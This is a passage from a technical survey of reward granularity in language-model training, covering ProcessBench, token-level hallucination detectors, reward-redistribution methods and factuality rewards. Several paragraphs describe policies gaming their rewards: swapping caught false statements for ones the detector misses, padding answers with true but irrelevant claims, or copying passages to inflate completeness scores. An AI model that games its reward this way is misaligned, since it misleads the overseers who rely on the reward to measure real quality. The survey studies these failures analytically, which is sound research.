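A scorer can predict the final verdict on a response well without being able to locate the error. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether scorers can locate errors in 3,400 step-by-step maths solutions, written by twelve open models for problems that range from school arithmetic to olympiad level. The scorer has to identify the first wrong step or report that every step is right. Steps after the first error don't count, because their correctness is ambiguous. If one step wrongly finds that x = 2, the next can follow from it by valid algebra but still not lead to the right answer.

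Experts with doctoral-level training in maths labelled the solutions. At least three had to agree on the same step, and Zheng and colleagues added up to two more experts when the first three did not agree. They discarded about 30% of solutions. Even among the faulty solutions they kept from the hardest set, the first three experts had agreed only 47.8% of the time, although they had reference solutions. Maths has a clearer standard of correctness than essay writing, so people would probably disagree more about where an essay goes wrong.

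The benchmark's score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of faulty solutions in which the scorer names the right step, and the share of sound solutions that it passes. A scorer that passes everything gets 0 on the first and therefore 0 overall. With accuracies of 60% and 90%, F1 is 72. Nikulkov reports these averages over the four problem sets:

| Scorer | What its training labels judge | Average F1 |
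|---|---|---|
| TCRM, 8B, general preference data | Whole responses | 23.7 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Steps | 42.1 |
| Implicit PRM, 8B | Final answers | 43.2 |
| TCRM, 8B, maths data | Final answers | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Steps | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Steps | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Steps | 78.3 |

Size is not the main reason for the gap between 44.9 and 78.3, since a 7-billion-parameter model trained on step labels scores 73.5. Step labels don't explain the whole gap either, because the Qwen scorers start from a model specialised in maths, whereas TCRM starts from a general-purpose one. Skywork's PRM was also trained on step labels, but it scored below TCRM.

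Part of the gap comes from what the scorers learn to predict. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labels that estimate a step's value for reaching the right answer from labels that record whether the step is correct. Scorers trained on final answers learn value, but ProcessBench tests correctness. The two often differ. Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in 3.5% of the school arithmetic solutions that reached the right final answer, and in 51.8% of such solutions in the hardest set. A scorer that predicted the final answer perfectly would still let many of these wrong steps pass. Value is the right quantity for dividing up an existing reward, but a developer who wants every statement in a response to be true needs correctness.

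TCRM with the same Llama base, trained on general preferences, picked the better response from its first half 84.7% of the time, but its ProcessBench score of 23.7 was the lowest in the table. This result is the most relevant to ordinary conversation. It suggests that predicting which answer people will like is a different skill from finding an error in a maths solution.

Nikulkov claimed the best score among outcome-trained models in April 2026, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) has since tested another outcome-trained PRM on the benchmark. Step labels still help. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) improved on a conventionally trained PRM by 9.2%, but the Qwen PRM, which had far more step-level supervision, remained the strongest overall in its comparison. A PRM trained on automatically guessed step labels did very badly. There may be other ways to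 avoid step labelling, since *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trained a PRM without step labels that beat a baseline language-model judge by 8 to 14 points.

General models that reason before they answer can do better than the specialised scorers in the table. *GPRM* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 when prompted to find the error, and GPT-4o scored 61.9. Since o1-mini dates from 2024, newer reasoning models probably score higher. But a judge that writes out its reasoning for every step takes a lot of compute to run on every response during training.

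Nearly all of this evidence concerns maths. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, identifies only two open PRMs trained exclusively on reasoning outside maths. Zheng and colleagues found that the PRMs of 2024 typically failed to generalise even from easier maths problems to harder ones.

### Marking the wrong words

Token-level hallucination detectors mark individual words as false or unsupported, rather than whole steps. The main obstacle to training them is that few people have marked errors word by word. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, used language models to produce the labels. GPT-4o-mini wrote solutions to maths problems, and four models each quoted the fragments they considered wrong. Only 64% of the quotations matched the solution word for word, so o4-mini, one of the four models,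 corrected them until 98% could be located. Min and colleagues then averaged the four sets of marks, giving more weight to the more reliable models, and trained detectors called TokenHD on about 49,000 solutions.

The test labels combined the marks of two stronger models, GPT-5 and o3. Human raters, with help from another language model, scored a sample of the maths and science labels 4.63 out of 5. On flawed solutions to four sets of maths problems, the 8-billion-parameter detector had a standard token-level F1 of 64–69, which combines precision (the share of marked tokens that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong tokens that are marked). In solutions without errors, it left 96–99% of tokens unmarked.

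The detector also beat the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM by 30 to 57 points, but that comparison favours TokenHD. Min and colleagues gave every token in a step the PRM's score for the whole step, so the scores could not show which words within it were wrong.

Performance fell sharply outside the training data:

| Text under test | F1, trained on maths by GPT-4o-mini | F1, after mixed training |
|---|---|---|
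| Maths by GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Maths by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.4 | 42.5 |
| Code by GPT-4o-mini | 41.3–49.4 | 70.2–73.6 |
| Code by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22.4–27.6 | 56.8–68.2 |

Adding examples of code and of Gemini's writing to the training data largely fixed the detector's performance on code but barely improved it on Gemini's maths. The first detector also worked on solutions by two other models, and on science and finance problems, where it remained much better than the untrained model it was built on. It is therefore hard to predict which change of author will make a detector less accurate. This matters for reinforcement learning because the policy's writing changes throughout training.

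*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) measures faithfulness to supplied documents instead. An open model processes an answer twice, once with the documents and once without, and a small classifier uses the change in the model's internal representation of each token to predict whether the token is supported. The idea is that documents should affect the representation of a supported token more than that of an invented one. In one dataset, people marked the unsupported spans. In the other, GPT-4o labelled whole sentences, so every token in a flagged sentence counts as unsupported.

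On the human-labelled data, CORTEX reached an average precision of 0.55–0.59, compared with 0.42–0.46 for the best earlier method. A perfect ranking, with every unsupported token above every supported one, scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.05 because unsupported text is rare. CORTEX led at the token level in all six combinations of dataset and model. But when Furumai and colleagues used the highest token score to judge whether an answer contained any unsupported content, CORTEX was clearly ahead in only one of the six, about level in three and behind in two. They suggest that judging the whole answer may need global signals that token scores miss.

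At least one detector of this type often misses contradictions. In *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, Yamada and Arase (2026) trained a model to predict hidden words of an answer from its source, and treated words it could not predict as unsupported. They checked 700 words by hand. The model misclassified 12 of the 71 words that had no basis in the source and 32 of the 41 that contradicted it, probably because a contradicting word often fits the topic or even appears in the source in connection with something else. The method's overall F1 on answers to questions was 54.8, compared with 64.4 for an earlier detector, LettuceDetect.

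Some of these detectors can score each token only once the response is complete. The model of Yamada and Arase uses the words on both sides of the hidden one, and CORTEX smooths each token's score using the scores before and after it. A training system could still use these scores, since it usually updates the policy after a response has ended.

### What reward models notice when a solution is damaged

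Deliberately altering the input shows more directly what a reward model responds to. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) altered maths problems and their solutions and measured how much the reward changed. They removed the question, swapped it for another, or replaced its numbers with random ones. In other tests they removed the first half of the steps, the second half, or everything except the final answer. For process reward models (PRMs), they used the last step's score as the score for the whole solution.

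Removing the question changed the reward least, swapping in a different question had a moderate effect, and changing the numbers had the largest effect of the three. Removing all the steps changed the reward more than removing the question or half of the steps. Xu and colleagues conclude that rewards depend mainly on whether a text is consistent and complete, and little on whether it solves the problem.

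The ranking of solutions, which matters more in practice than the size of the reward, remained useful in most of these tests. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 64.4% on four sets of problems. When a reward model chose the best of 16 solutions to each problem, the average rose to 66.5%. It was still 66.1% when the question was removed from the reward model's input, and 65.5% when the first half of the steps was removed.

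This is weaker evidence of a defect than the paper's title suggests. A maths solution usually restates the numbers it needs, so a reader could often judge it without the question too. A lower score for half a solution may also be right, since an unfinished solution can still fail. The moderate change in scores when questions were swapped is more worrying, because a sound solution to another problem is useless to the user. If scorers for general text behave the same way, they may reward an answer that is coherent but misses the question. But Xu and colleagues tested maths solutions, so their results do not show whether a reward model would detect two contradictory paragraphs in a long essay.

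### From fixed text to a changing policy

All of these tests use text collected beforehand. Liu and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy on such text may not match its performance when it selects answers, guides a search or trains a policy.

Nikulkov's own training run used TCRM both as the reward model and, with a small trainable addition, as the critic in PPO. A judge model preferred the resulting policy's responses in 33.7% of comparisons and those of ordinary PPO in 34.3%, with the rest tied or dependent on the order of presentation. TCRM's much better scoring of half-finished responses therefore made no measurable difference to the text. This is not very surprising, because an ordinary critic becomes accurate within 20–30 training steps, and the run used the simple PPO formula, in which errors in V only add noise. A version without the trainable addition did cut peak memory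 by 27% and the time per step by 19%.

Using a scorer's output as the reward is riskier, because training then changes which errors appear in the text being scored. Suppose a detector catches 90 of every 100 false statements in a fixed set of responses. If training removes exactly the kinds it catches, the 10 that remain are all ones it misses, so the unchanged detector catches none of the false statements in the policy's new text. The policy may also replace the statements that were caught with false ones that the detector misses, which raises the reward without making the responses more accurate.

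## Training experiments that compare reward granularity on overall quality

Researchers test whether finer rewards produce better responses by training copies of the same model with rewards at different levels of detail and comparing the results. The cleanest experiments change only how the reward is divided. Many others also change what the reward measures or which model supplies it, so any improvement may not come from the finer division.

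### Separate rewards for separate faults

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran one experiment that isolated the effect of reward granularity. They trained GPT-2 Large to continue prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, with rewards from Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector. In one version, the detector scored only the finished text. In the other, it scored the text after every sentence, and each sentence's reward was the drop in toxicity it caused. Because these sentence rewards telescope, the difference in total reward between two continuations of the same prompt is the same in both versions.

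Rewarding each sentence reduced toxicity to 0.081, compared with 0.130 for a single reward on the whole text and 0.192 before training. Perplexity, a rough measure of fluency on which lower is better, was 9.77 with sentence rewards and 11.75 with the single reward. Length can't explain much of the difference, because Wu and colleagues capped the text at 48 tokens. The same policy is optimal under both rewards, so the gain probably reflects faster learning within the same amount of training. But the detector that measured toxicity also supplied the reward, and a 48-token text leaves little room for faults that involve the text as a whole.

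Wu and colleagues' second experiment is closer to ordinary use. They trained T5-Large, which had already learned to imitate 1,000 example answers, to answer questions from supplied passages. Annotators marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text by sub-sentence, marked false or unverifiable facts by sentence, and judged missing information over the whole answer. The researchers chose the two smaller units because annotators seldom agreed on the exact boundaries of an error but agreed fairly well on which sub-sentence or sentence contained it.

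Three reward models learned these judgements. Each sub-sentence and each sentence received +1 or −1, while completeness received one score for the whole response, given at the end. Even the relevance model took the question and the full answer as input before labelling any sub-sentence, so its rewards were assigned locally but based on the whole response.

The baseline used one reward model, trained on the same annotators' choices between whole answers. The table gives the results as scored by the three fine-grained reward models.

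| Training | Sub-sentences free of relevance and coherence errors | Sentences free of factual errors | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 |
| One preference reward | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
| Three fine-grained rewards | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |

Human evaluation of 200 answers showed similar trends. On completeness, people preferred the fine-grained model's answer 39 times and the baseline's 19 times, with 142 ties. On overall quality, they preferred the fine-grained model's answer 61 times and the baseline's 49 times, with 90 ties, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Factual accuracy clearly improved. Relevance and coherence, which the annotators marked as a single category, improved over the baseline but hardly at all over imitation alone.

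The baseline was also weak. Its reward model agreed with people's choices in only 57.2% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, while the completeness model reached 70.9% on its own narrower comparison. Annotators needed about six minutes per question for either kind of feedback, so marking specific faults may be a better use of their time. The experiment is stronger evidence for asking people about specific faults than for dividing a reward into smaller pieces.

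Wu and colleagues did not match answers for length, which their rewards affected. The factuality model passed 82% of sentences, so each additional typical sentence added about 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64 to the reward before weighting. When they removed the relevance reward, the policy copied large parts of the passages, which raised the average length from 102 to 179 and the completeness score from 0.27 to 0.74.

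### Ways to divide a single score

Later methods mostly avoid this annotation by starting from a reward for the whole response. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) introduced Attention Based Credit (ABC), which divides this reward among the tokens according to the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each token. *RED*, described earlier, gives each token a reward equal to the change it causes in the reward model's score.

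RTO, a method by Zhong and colleagues, trains a model on preferences with DPO, then uses its log-ratios as token rewards for PPO. *S2T-RLHF* divides the score first among sentences, then among each sentence's tokens.

Suppose a user asks whether whales have gills, the policy answers "No. Whales breathe air", and the reward model scores the answer 2.0. The invented numbers below, which omit punctuation and the end token, show how differently the four methods can treat this answer.

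| Token | Attention (ABC) | Change in score (*RED*) | Log-ratio (RTO) | Sentence, then token (*S2T-RLHF*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.2 | +1.2 | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| Whales | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| breathe | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| air | 0.8 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 2.0 |

In the attention column, the reward model gives 10% of its attention to "No" and 40% to "air". In the next column, its score is 0.5 for the question alone, then 1.7, 1.6, 1.5 and 2.0 after successive tokens. The total is 1.5, the final score minus the question's 0.5. The log-ratio column shows the case where preference training doubled the probability of "No" from 0.45 to 0.9 and changed nothing else, with a β of 1. Its total is a separate estimate of quality and need not match the reward model's. In the last column, each sentence gets half the score.

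All four columns could come from the same answer, and no human has judged which one is right. *SCAR* (2025) calls attention weights a heuristic proxy for importance and uses Shapley values instead. A Shapley value is a piece's average contribution when it is added to different combinations of the other pieces. This clearly defines a fair division, but the contributions are still calculated from the reward model's scores, including scores for texts with pieces missing.

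*S2T-RLHF* also estimates each sentence's influence on the reward by deleting words. It creates up to three versions of a sentence, each missing a different word, and records how much the reward changes. A bargaining formula turns the resulting estimates into shares of the reward. A small network, trained alongside the policy, then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

### What redistribution gained in training

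Li and colleagues trained each of three models twice, once with ordinary PPO and once with *RED*, using the same reward model for both. GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won and lost.

| Task | Model | PPO: won / lost | *RED*: won / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
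| Question answering | LLaMA 7B | 33.5 / 31.5 | 59.5 / 20.5 |
| Question answering | Llama 3 8B | 38.0 / 25.5 | 44.5 / 31.5 |
| Question answering | Qwen2.5 7B | 28.5 / 22.0 | 33.5 / 28.5 |
| Summaries | LLaMA 7B | 56.5 / 41.5 | 65.5 / 32.5 |
| Summaries | Llama 3 8B | 79.0 / 19.5 | 78.5 / 21.5 |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 7B | 61.5 / 30.5 | 67.0 / 23.0 |

*RED* greatly improved the oldest model's results on both tasks and also improved Qwen2.5's on summaries. In the other three rows, it made almost no difference to the balance of wins and losses. For question answering with Llama 3, wins rose by 6.5 points and losses by 6 points because GPT-4 judged fewer comparisons to be ties. The reward model's average score for the same responses rose from 3.97 to 5.63, so *RED* improved the policy by the reward model's measure but hardly by GPT-4's. Neither measure adjusts for response length.

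ABC did worse than plain PPO in question answering. With Llama 3, it won 28% of comparisons and lost 52.5%. Li and colleagues suggest that attention weights do not accurately reflect what the reward model scores highly. In summarization, however, ABC came close to PPO overall and won slightly more often than PPO with LLaMA 7B.

In another test, Li and colleagues added random noise to the token rewards and adjusted the last reward to keep the total the same. Training on these noisy rewards still beat training on the single reward when the noise varied as much as the token rewards. The gains therefore don't depend on precise credit for every token. That would explain why *RED* helps even though ordinary reward models judge half-finished responses poorly.

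Redistribution can also worsen a conflict between two rewards. Li and colleagues applied *RED* to an algorithm without a critic, using a dataset with separate rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. LLaMA's helpfulness score rose from 1.33 to 2.27, but the share of responses that the harmlessness model classified as safe fell from 44% to 37%. With PPO, *RED* improved or maintained safety.

### Whether a token is too small a unit

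In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that a token is often too small to judge. Llama 3.1 splits text into pieces such as "Brit", "cod" and "redd", which mean little without the next piece. Most reward models process text from left to right, so they have to score such a piece before processing the rest of the word.

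Their alternative is a segment, a short run of tokens that forms a unit of meaning. They find the boundaries using entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. The start of a phrase is usually harder to predict than the rest, so a token begins a new segment when the entropy passes a threshold. The reward model scores each segment in context, and training adjusts the scores until the preferred response in each pair has the higher average, so nobody has to label segments. During PPO, the tokens in a segment share its reward equally.

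Yin and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each unit on a collection of public preference datasets, then used each to train the same starting models. They measured quality on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model judges responses to 805 instructions. The percentages below are length-controlled win rates, which correct for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

| Starting model | Before training | Whole response | Token | Segment |
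|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini Instruct, 3.8B | 18.9 | 27.1 | 27.8 | 31.1 |
| Phi-3.1-mini, 3.8B | 14.9 | 19.4 | 22.5 | 26.2 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 16.3 | 21.2 | 23.8 | 25.1 |

On AlpacaEval 2.0, after correction for response length, segment rewards beat whole-response rewards by about 4 to 7 points, and token rewards came between the two. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests scored without a length correction, token rewards did worse than whole-response rewards with the first model (27.2% against 31.3%) but better with the other two. Yin and colleagues tried sentence rewards only with the first model, where they had the lowest corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 score, 25.6%. Sentence rewards also produced the longest responses, and their uncorrected score of 32.9% ranked second.

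These are the best-controlled results for overall quality in this group of experiments, but two further tests complicate the explanation. The first concerns normalisation, the rescaling of rewards that keeps PPO stable. Yin and colleagues rescaled each segment's reward according to the segment's position in the response. With no rescaling, or with either of two simpler forms, segment rewards scored only 17–20%, compared with 27.1% for a single reward per response. How rewards were rescaled therefore mattered more than whether they were given to segments or whole responses.

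The second test varies the reward model and the granularity of its reward separately. When the segment model gave one combined score per response, the win rate was 27.2%, almost the same as with an ordinary reward model. Its advantage therefore came from spreading the reward through the response, not from judging whole responses better. When an ordinary reward model scored each segment, the win rate was 14.4%, lower than before training, and the average response shrank from 2,164 characters to 691. This result would fit a reward that adds up the scores themselves, many of them negative, instead of the changes in score that *RED* uses.

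Some evidence suggests that segment scores can reflect the earlier text. When a response about earthquakes repeated the same sentence several times, the segment model gave the repetitions low rewards. In another response, the token model rewarded some pieces of the words "Truths" and "meditation" but not others. Yin and colleagues chose both examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often the segment model gives low rewards to repetition, or whether it would do the same for a contradiction.

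The win rates don't show which qualities improved. A judge may prefer a response for its accuracy, organisation, tone or level of detail, and a gain in one can hide a loss in another. A policy could win more often while making just as many false statements. To show that segment rewards improve coherence, an experimenter would have to count contradictions or broken references in the responses.

### Sentences before tokens

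*S2T-RLHF* makes a similar argument about units but emphasizes noise more. People's preferences apply to whole responses, and the reward model only estimates them. Dividing the estimate very finely can turn small errors in the reward model into large differences between neighbouring tokens. The method therefore limits how far a token's update can differ from the update for the whole response.

The main experiment trained Gemma 2 9B on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. *S2T-RLHF* won 53% of comparisons and lost 36.5% against ordinary training with a single reward, won about 52% and lost 38% against ABC, and won 48% and lost 43% against the method from *SCAR*. These figures are not corrected for length. On prompts from other datasets, a reward model used as the judge preferred ABC in two of four cases and *SCAR* in one.

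The experiment also tested each half of the method alone. The sentence-only version gave every token in a sentence the same credit, and the token-only version gave every sentence the same share. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the full method led the sentence-only version by 19 points and the token-only version by 7. With the reward model as judge, the leads were 5 and 9 points. The token half therefore contributed more under the first judge and the sentence half more under the second, so the results don't establish that sentences are the better unit for quality.

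The stronger argument for sentence-level rewards is stability. Late in training, the token-only policy had drifted 1.7 times as far from the starting model as the policy trained with a single reward, while the sentence-only policy had drifted 1.2 times as far. But the full method had drifted 1.6 times as far, and its reward scores varied most. PPO's training objective jumped least between steps with the full method, although the differences between methods were smaller than the reported spread of this measure.

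In an illustrative run at a high learning rate, ABC and *SCAR* became unstable. Their rewards fell below zero and stayed there for much of training, and ABC's distance from the starting model began to swing sharply after about 450 steps. *S2T-RLHF* remained stable. The run shows that training can go badly even when a reward preserves its total, but one run is weak evidence of how often this happens.

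The extra scoring slows training. One training step took 21.2 seconds with *S2T-RLHF*, 27.0 with *SCAR*, 13.2 with ABC and 11.7 with a single reward. All methods trained for the same number of steps, but the single-reward method could have trained for 1.8 times as many in the time that *S2T-RLHF* needed. A comparison at equal training time might reduce or remove the advantage.

### From steps to tokens in maths

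Maths offers a more objective measure of success than a judge's preference. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* starts from the score that a PRM gives each step and estimates how much that score would change if a neutral padding token replaced each token in turn. A calculation based on the PRM's gradients produces all these estimates at once. The method, P2T, then sets

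token reward = step score × (1 + η × token's share of influence)

where the shares within a step add up to 1 and η is 0.5 by default. P2T adds this reward to GRPO's advantage. Unlike *RED*, it gives every token the full step score plus a little more, so the token rewards don't add up to the original score.

In the central comparison, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on maths problems and its accuracy was averaged over seven benchmarks. Accuracy was 48.0% when only the final answer was rewarded, 50.6% when step scores were added, and 53.8% when the extra credit was divided among tokens. The last gain, of 3.2 points, is the clearest evidence here for token-level credit, because both runs used the same process reward model. Response length doesn't directly affect this measure, since only the answer counts.

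It is less clear why the method works. In a step of 100 tokens, the average share of influence is 1%, so the average token's reward rises by only 0.5%. Even a token with a fifth of the influence gets only 10% more than the step score. Yet halving η to 0.25 still gave 53.5%, while setting it to zero gave 50.6%. Surprisingly, this small adjustment has a large effect that barely depends on the adjustment's size. Repeated training runs would help show how much of the gain is reliable.

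P2T also ignores whether a token raised or lowered the step's score. A word that makes a good step slightly worse therefore still gets extra reward for its influence. A version that took the direction into account did worse, at 52.6%, which makes it harder to attribute the improvement to correctly identifying helpful and harmful tokens. The choice of PRM mattered about as much as the method, with accuracy ranging from 50.0% to 53.8% across three PRMs.

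A separate comparison included two methods that, like RTO, use log-ratios as token rewards. PRIME trains a reward model on final answers during reinforcement learning, while SPRO uses the log-ratio between the policy and the starting model. All runs began with the same 7-billion-parameter model and trained on maths and code. GRPO averaged 33.5%, PRIME 36.0%, SPRO 38.4% and P2T 40.7%. PRIME beat GRPO on all four maths benchmarks but scored about two points lower on both coding benchmarks.

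P2T also reached GRPO's best score on one competition benchmark in a quarter to a third of the training steps. Faster learning is useful when training is expensive, but it doesn't mean the reward captures more of what users want. These experiments measured whether the final answer was right, not whether the explanation was coherent or useful to a reader.

### A stronger model as a token-level scorer

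On-policy distillation gets a dense signal from a stronger model, called the teacher. The policy writes a response, and the teacher calculates how probable it finds each token that the policy chose. The reward for a token is

log [teacher's probability / policy's probability]

This reward is the drift penalty with its sign reversed and the teacher in place of the starting model. The average total reward for a response is highest when the policy matches the teacher exactly, so training on it does not push the policy beyond the teacher.

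The teacher's probability for a token depends on all the text before it, so a token reward can reflect a fault that involves much earlier text. In the museum example, suppose that after "open every day" the policy gives the word "closed" a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.01. The reward for "closed" is then log(0.01/0.4), or about −3.7. A token reward can also penalize an omission. In the egg example, the teacher would probably give the end token a low probability until the answer states the number of minutes. If that probability is 0.1 and the policy's is 0.8, the reward for stopping early is about −2.1.

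So a teacher can penalise contradictions and omissions without a separate judge of whole responses, as long as its predictions take them into account. The size of the penalties depends on the teacher and on how the policy writes. The experiments with *RED*, segments, *S2T-RLHF* and P2T did not include such a teacher, so they don't show how distillation compares with a response-level reward for coherence.

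The signal can also be wrong in predictable ways. A teacher that has learned a false date will reward the policy for repeating it, and it can penalize a correct but unusual phrase. The penalty can also fall on the wrong token. If each token gets only its own log-ratio, "closed" is penalized even when the mistake was "every day".

Errors early in a response are a particular problem because the teacher has to continue from what the policy wrote. If the policy wrote that a museum is "open every day", the teacher may assign a high probability to "including Mondays", even if the museum closes on Mondays. The continuation is coherent and earns no penalty, but it repeats the error.

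## Training experiments on factual accuracy

Experiments on factual accuracy usually check responses against outside evidence, such as web pages or documents supplied with the question, because a teacher model can pass on its own errors. This makes false statements fairly easy to penalise, but it is harder to stop the policy from avoiding penalties by saying less or by making true but irrelevant statements.

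### From claims to rewards

Usually, a language model first splits the response into claims. A model then labels each claim as supported or unsupported, using evidence from a search engine or the supplied documents. The training system either combines the labels into one reward for the response or maps them back onto tokens.

The answer "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and stands in Lyon" makes one true claim and one false one. A response-level reward might be its factual precision, 0.5, which GRPO would turn into the same advantage for every token. A token-level reward could penalise only "Lyon".

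A stricter, binary reward is 1 only if the evidence supports every claim. Suppose each claim has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others. A one-claim answer then earns the reward 95% of the time, a ten-claim answer 60% and a fifty-claim answer 8%. Rewarding precision weakens the pressure to write short answers, because the expected share of true claims is 95% at any length. But the policy can still raise its precision by keeping only the claims most likely to be true. Neither reward accounts for omissions, because the pipeline checks only the claims an answer makes.

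### One reward for the whole answer

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to reason at length made more unsupported claims than comparable models without that training. Across six benchmarks, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had an average precision of 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B. Chen and colleagues then designed a response-level reward to prevent both short answers and irrelevant ones.

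In their early experiments, the policy gave a detailed and precise answer that was clearly irrelevant, saying almost nothing about the person in the question. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", it replied that he was an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and offered information on immigration law instead. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

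Their reward for a properly formatted answer has three parts:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a judge model ranks the answer above one written by the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how strongly the reward depends on detail and overall quality, respectively. A badly formatted answer gets a reward of −1.

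The table compares two answers that contain only true claims, with λ and μ both set to 0.1 and a natural logarithm.

| Answer | Plain precision, F/T | First term, F/(T + 1) | Full reward, W = 0 | Full reward, W = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One claim | 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Fifty claims | 1 | 0.98 | 1.37 | 1.47 |

Plain precision gives the two answers the same score. Chen and colleagues added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and this alone strongly favours the longer answer. A fifty-claim answer with 24 false claims scores 26/51, or 0.51, on this term, while a single true claim scores 0.50.

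To test each part, Chen and colleagues varied the parts' weights when training Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO. The figures below are averages over the six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
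| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone did not reduce the number of supported claims, probably in part because the first term gives very short answers so little reward. But the win rate fell, and it fell further when the reward also included detail. Chen and colleagues found more general statements in the answers that were true but less relevant to the question. Precision and detail, the two measures based on claims, both improved while the judge preferred the answers less often.

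Adding the judge's preference largely fixed this. The paper's main results come from the model trained on precision and the judge's preference, with no weight on detail. Its rate of unsupported claims fell from 55.0% to 31.9%, and its answers contained 23% more supported claims. A large weight on detail brought the padding back, and the win rate dropped below 50% again.

The judge's bonus is also too small for a very short preferred answer to outscore a longer one that the judge does not prefer. With the main weights, an answer with fifty true claims gets 0.98 without the bonus. A preferred answer gets 0.99 with eight true claims, but only 0.975 with seven. In the egg example, "About six minutes" would get 0.6 with the bonus, while the four true sentences that omit the time would get 0.8 without it.

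Chen and colleagues found the same conflict between accuracy and overall quality when they trained a model with DPO on pairs of responses that differed widely in precision but were similar in length. This model reached 67.8% precision, almost the same as the main model, but its win rate was only 37.8%. The main model's advantage may therefore come as much from the judge in its reward as from learning on newly generated responses.

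Chen and colleagues used different models for training and evaluation. Llama 3.3 70B checked claims during training, and the models that come with VeriScore, an automatic fact-checking method, checked them in the final tests. Llama 3.1 8B judged overall quality during training, and GPT-4o judged it in the tests. Using different models reduces the risk that the policy exploited one model's quirks, but both claim checkers follow the VeriScore procedure and could miss the same errors. No people checked the results, because checking long answers by hand is expensive.

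The original VeriScore took about two minutes per response, which was too slow to be practical, so Chen and colleagues ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds. The checking models alone used 32 high-end GPUs.

### Moving credit to sentences and words

*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) uses the verdicts more locally. Its method, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), keeps the response's advantage but changes its sign for some sentences. A checker gives each sentence of the model's reasoning +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. The response's reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer matches the known one.

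GRPO converts the reward into an advantage A. FSPO then flips the sign of A for contradicted sentences if A is positive, and for supported sentences if A is negative. For example, in a response with an advantage of −0.8, supported sentences get +0.8, while contradicted and neutral sentences keep −0.8.

Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 questions with Wikipedia passages and 8,000 maths problems. The share of truthful answers on the TruthfulQA benchmark rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 35.7% to 75.5%. FSPO also beat a version of GRPO that used the same reward without changing any signs. The checker's verdicts were the same in both, so this comparison suggests that assigning credit to particular sentences helps. FSPO's responses were about as long as those from ordinary GRPO, but Li and Ng did not test whether long answers were complete.

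The size of every update in FSPO still depends on how the response compares with others in its group. Li and Ng argue that sentence verdicts keep the updates from vanishing when every final answer is wrong. This works only if the verdicts give the responses different total rewards. If all eight responses have the same total, the advantage A is zero, and changing its sign has no effect.

In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) drop the response-level advantage and assign credit directly to words. They first measured how localised the errors were in Qwen3-8B's answers to financial questions. Wrong tokens made up 2.77% of a response on average (median 1.87%), yet 94.7% of groups of eight responses contained at least one response with an unsupported claim. A binary reward would therefore penalise many responses that were almost entirely right.

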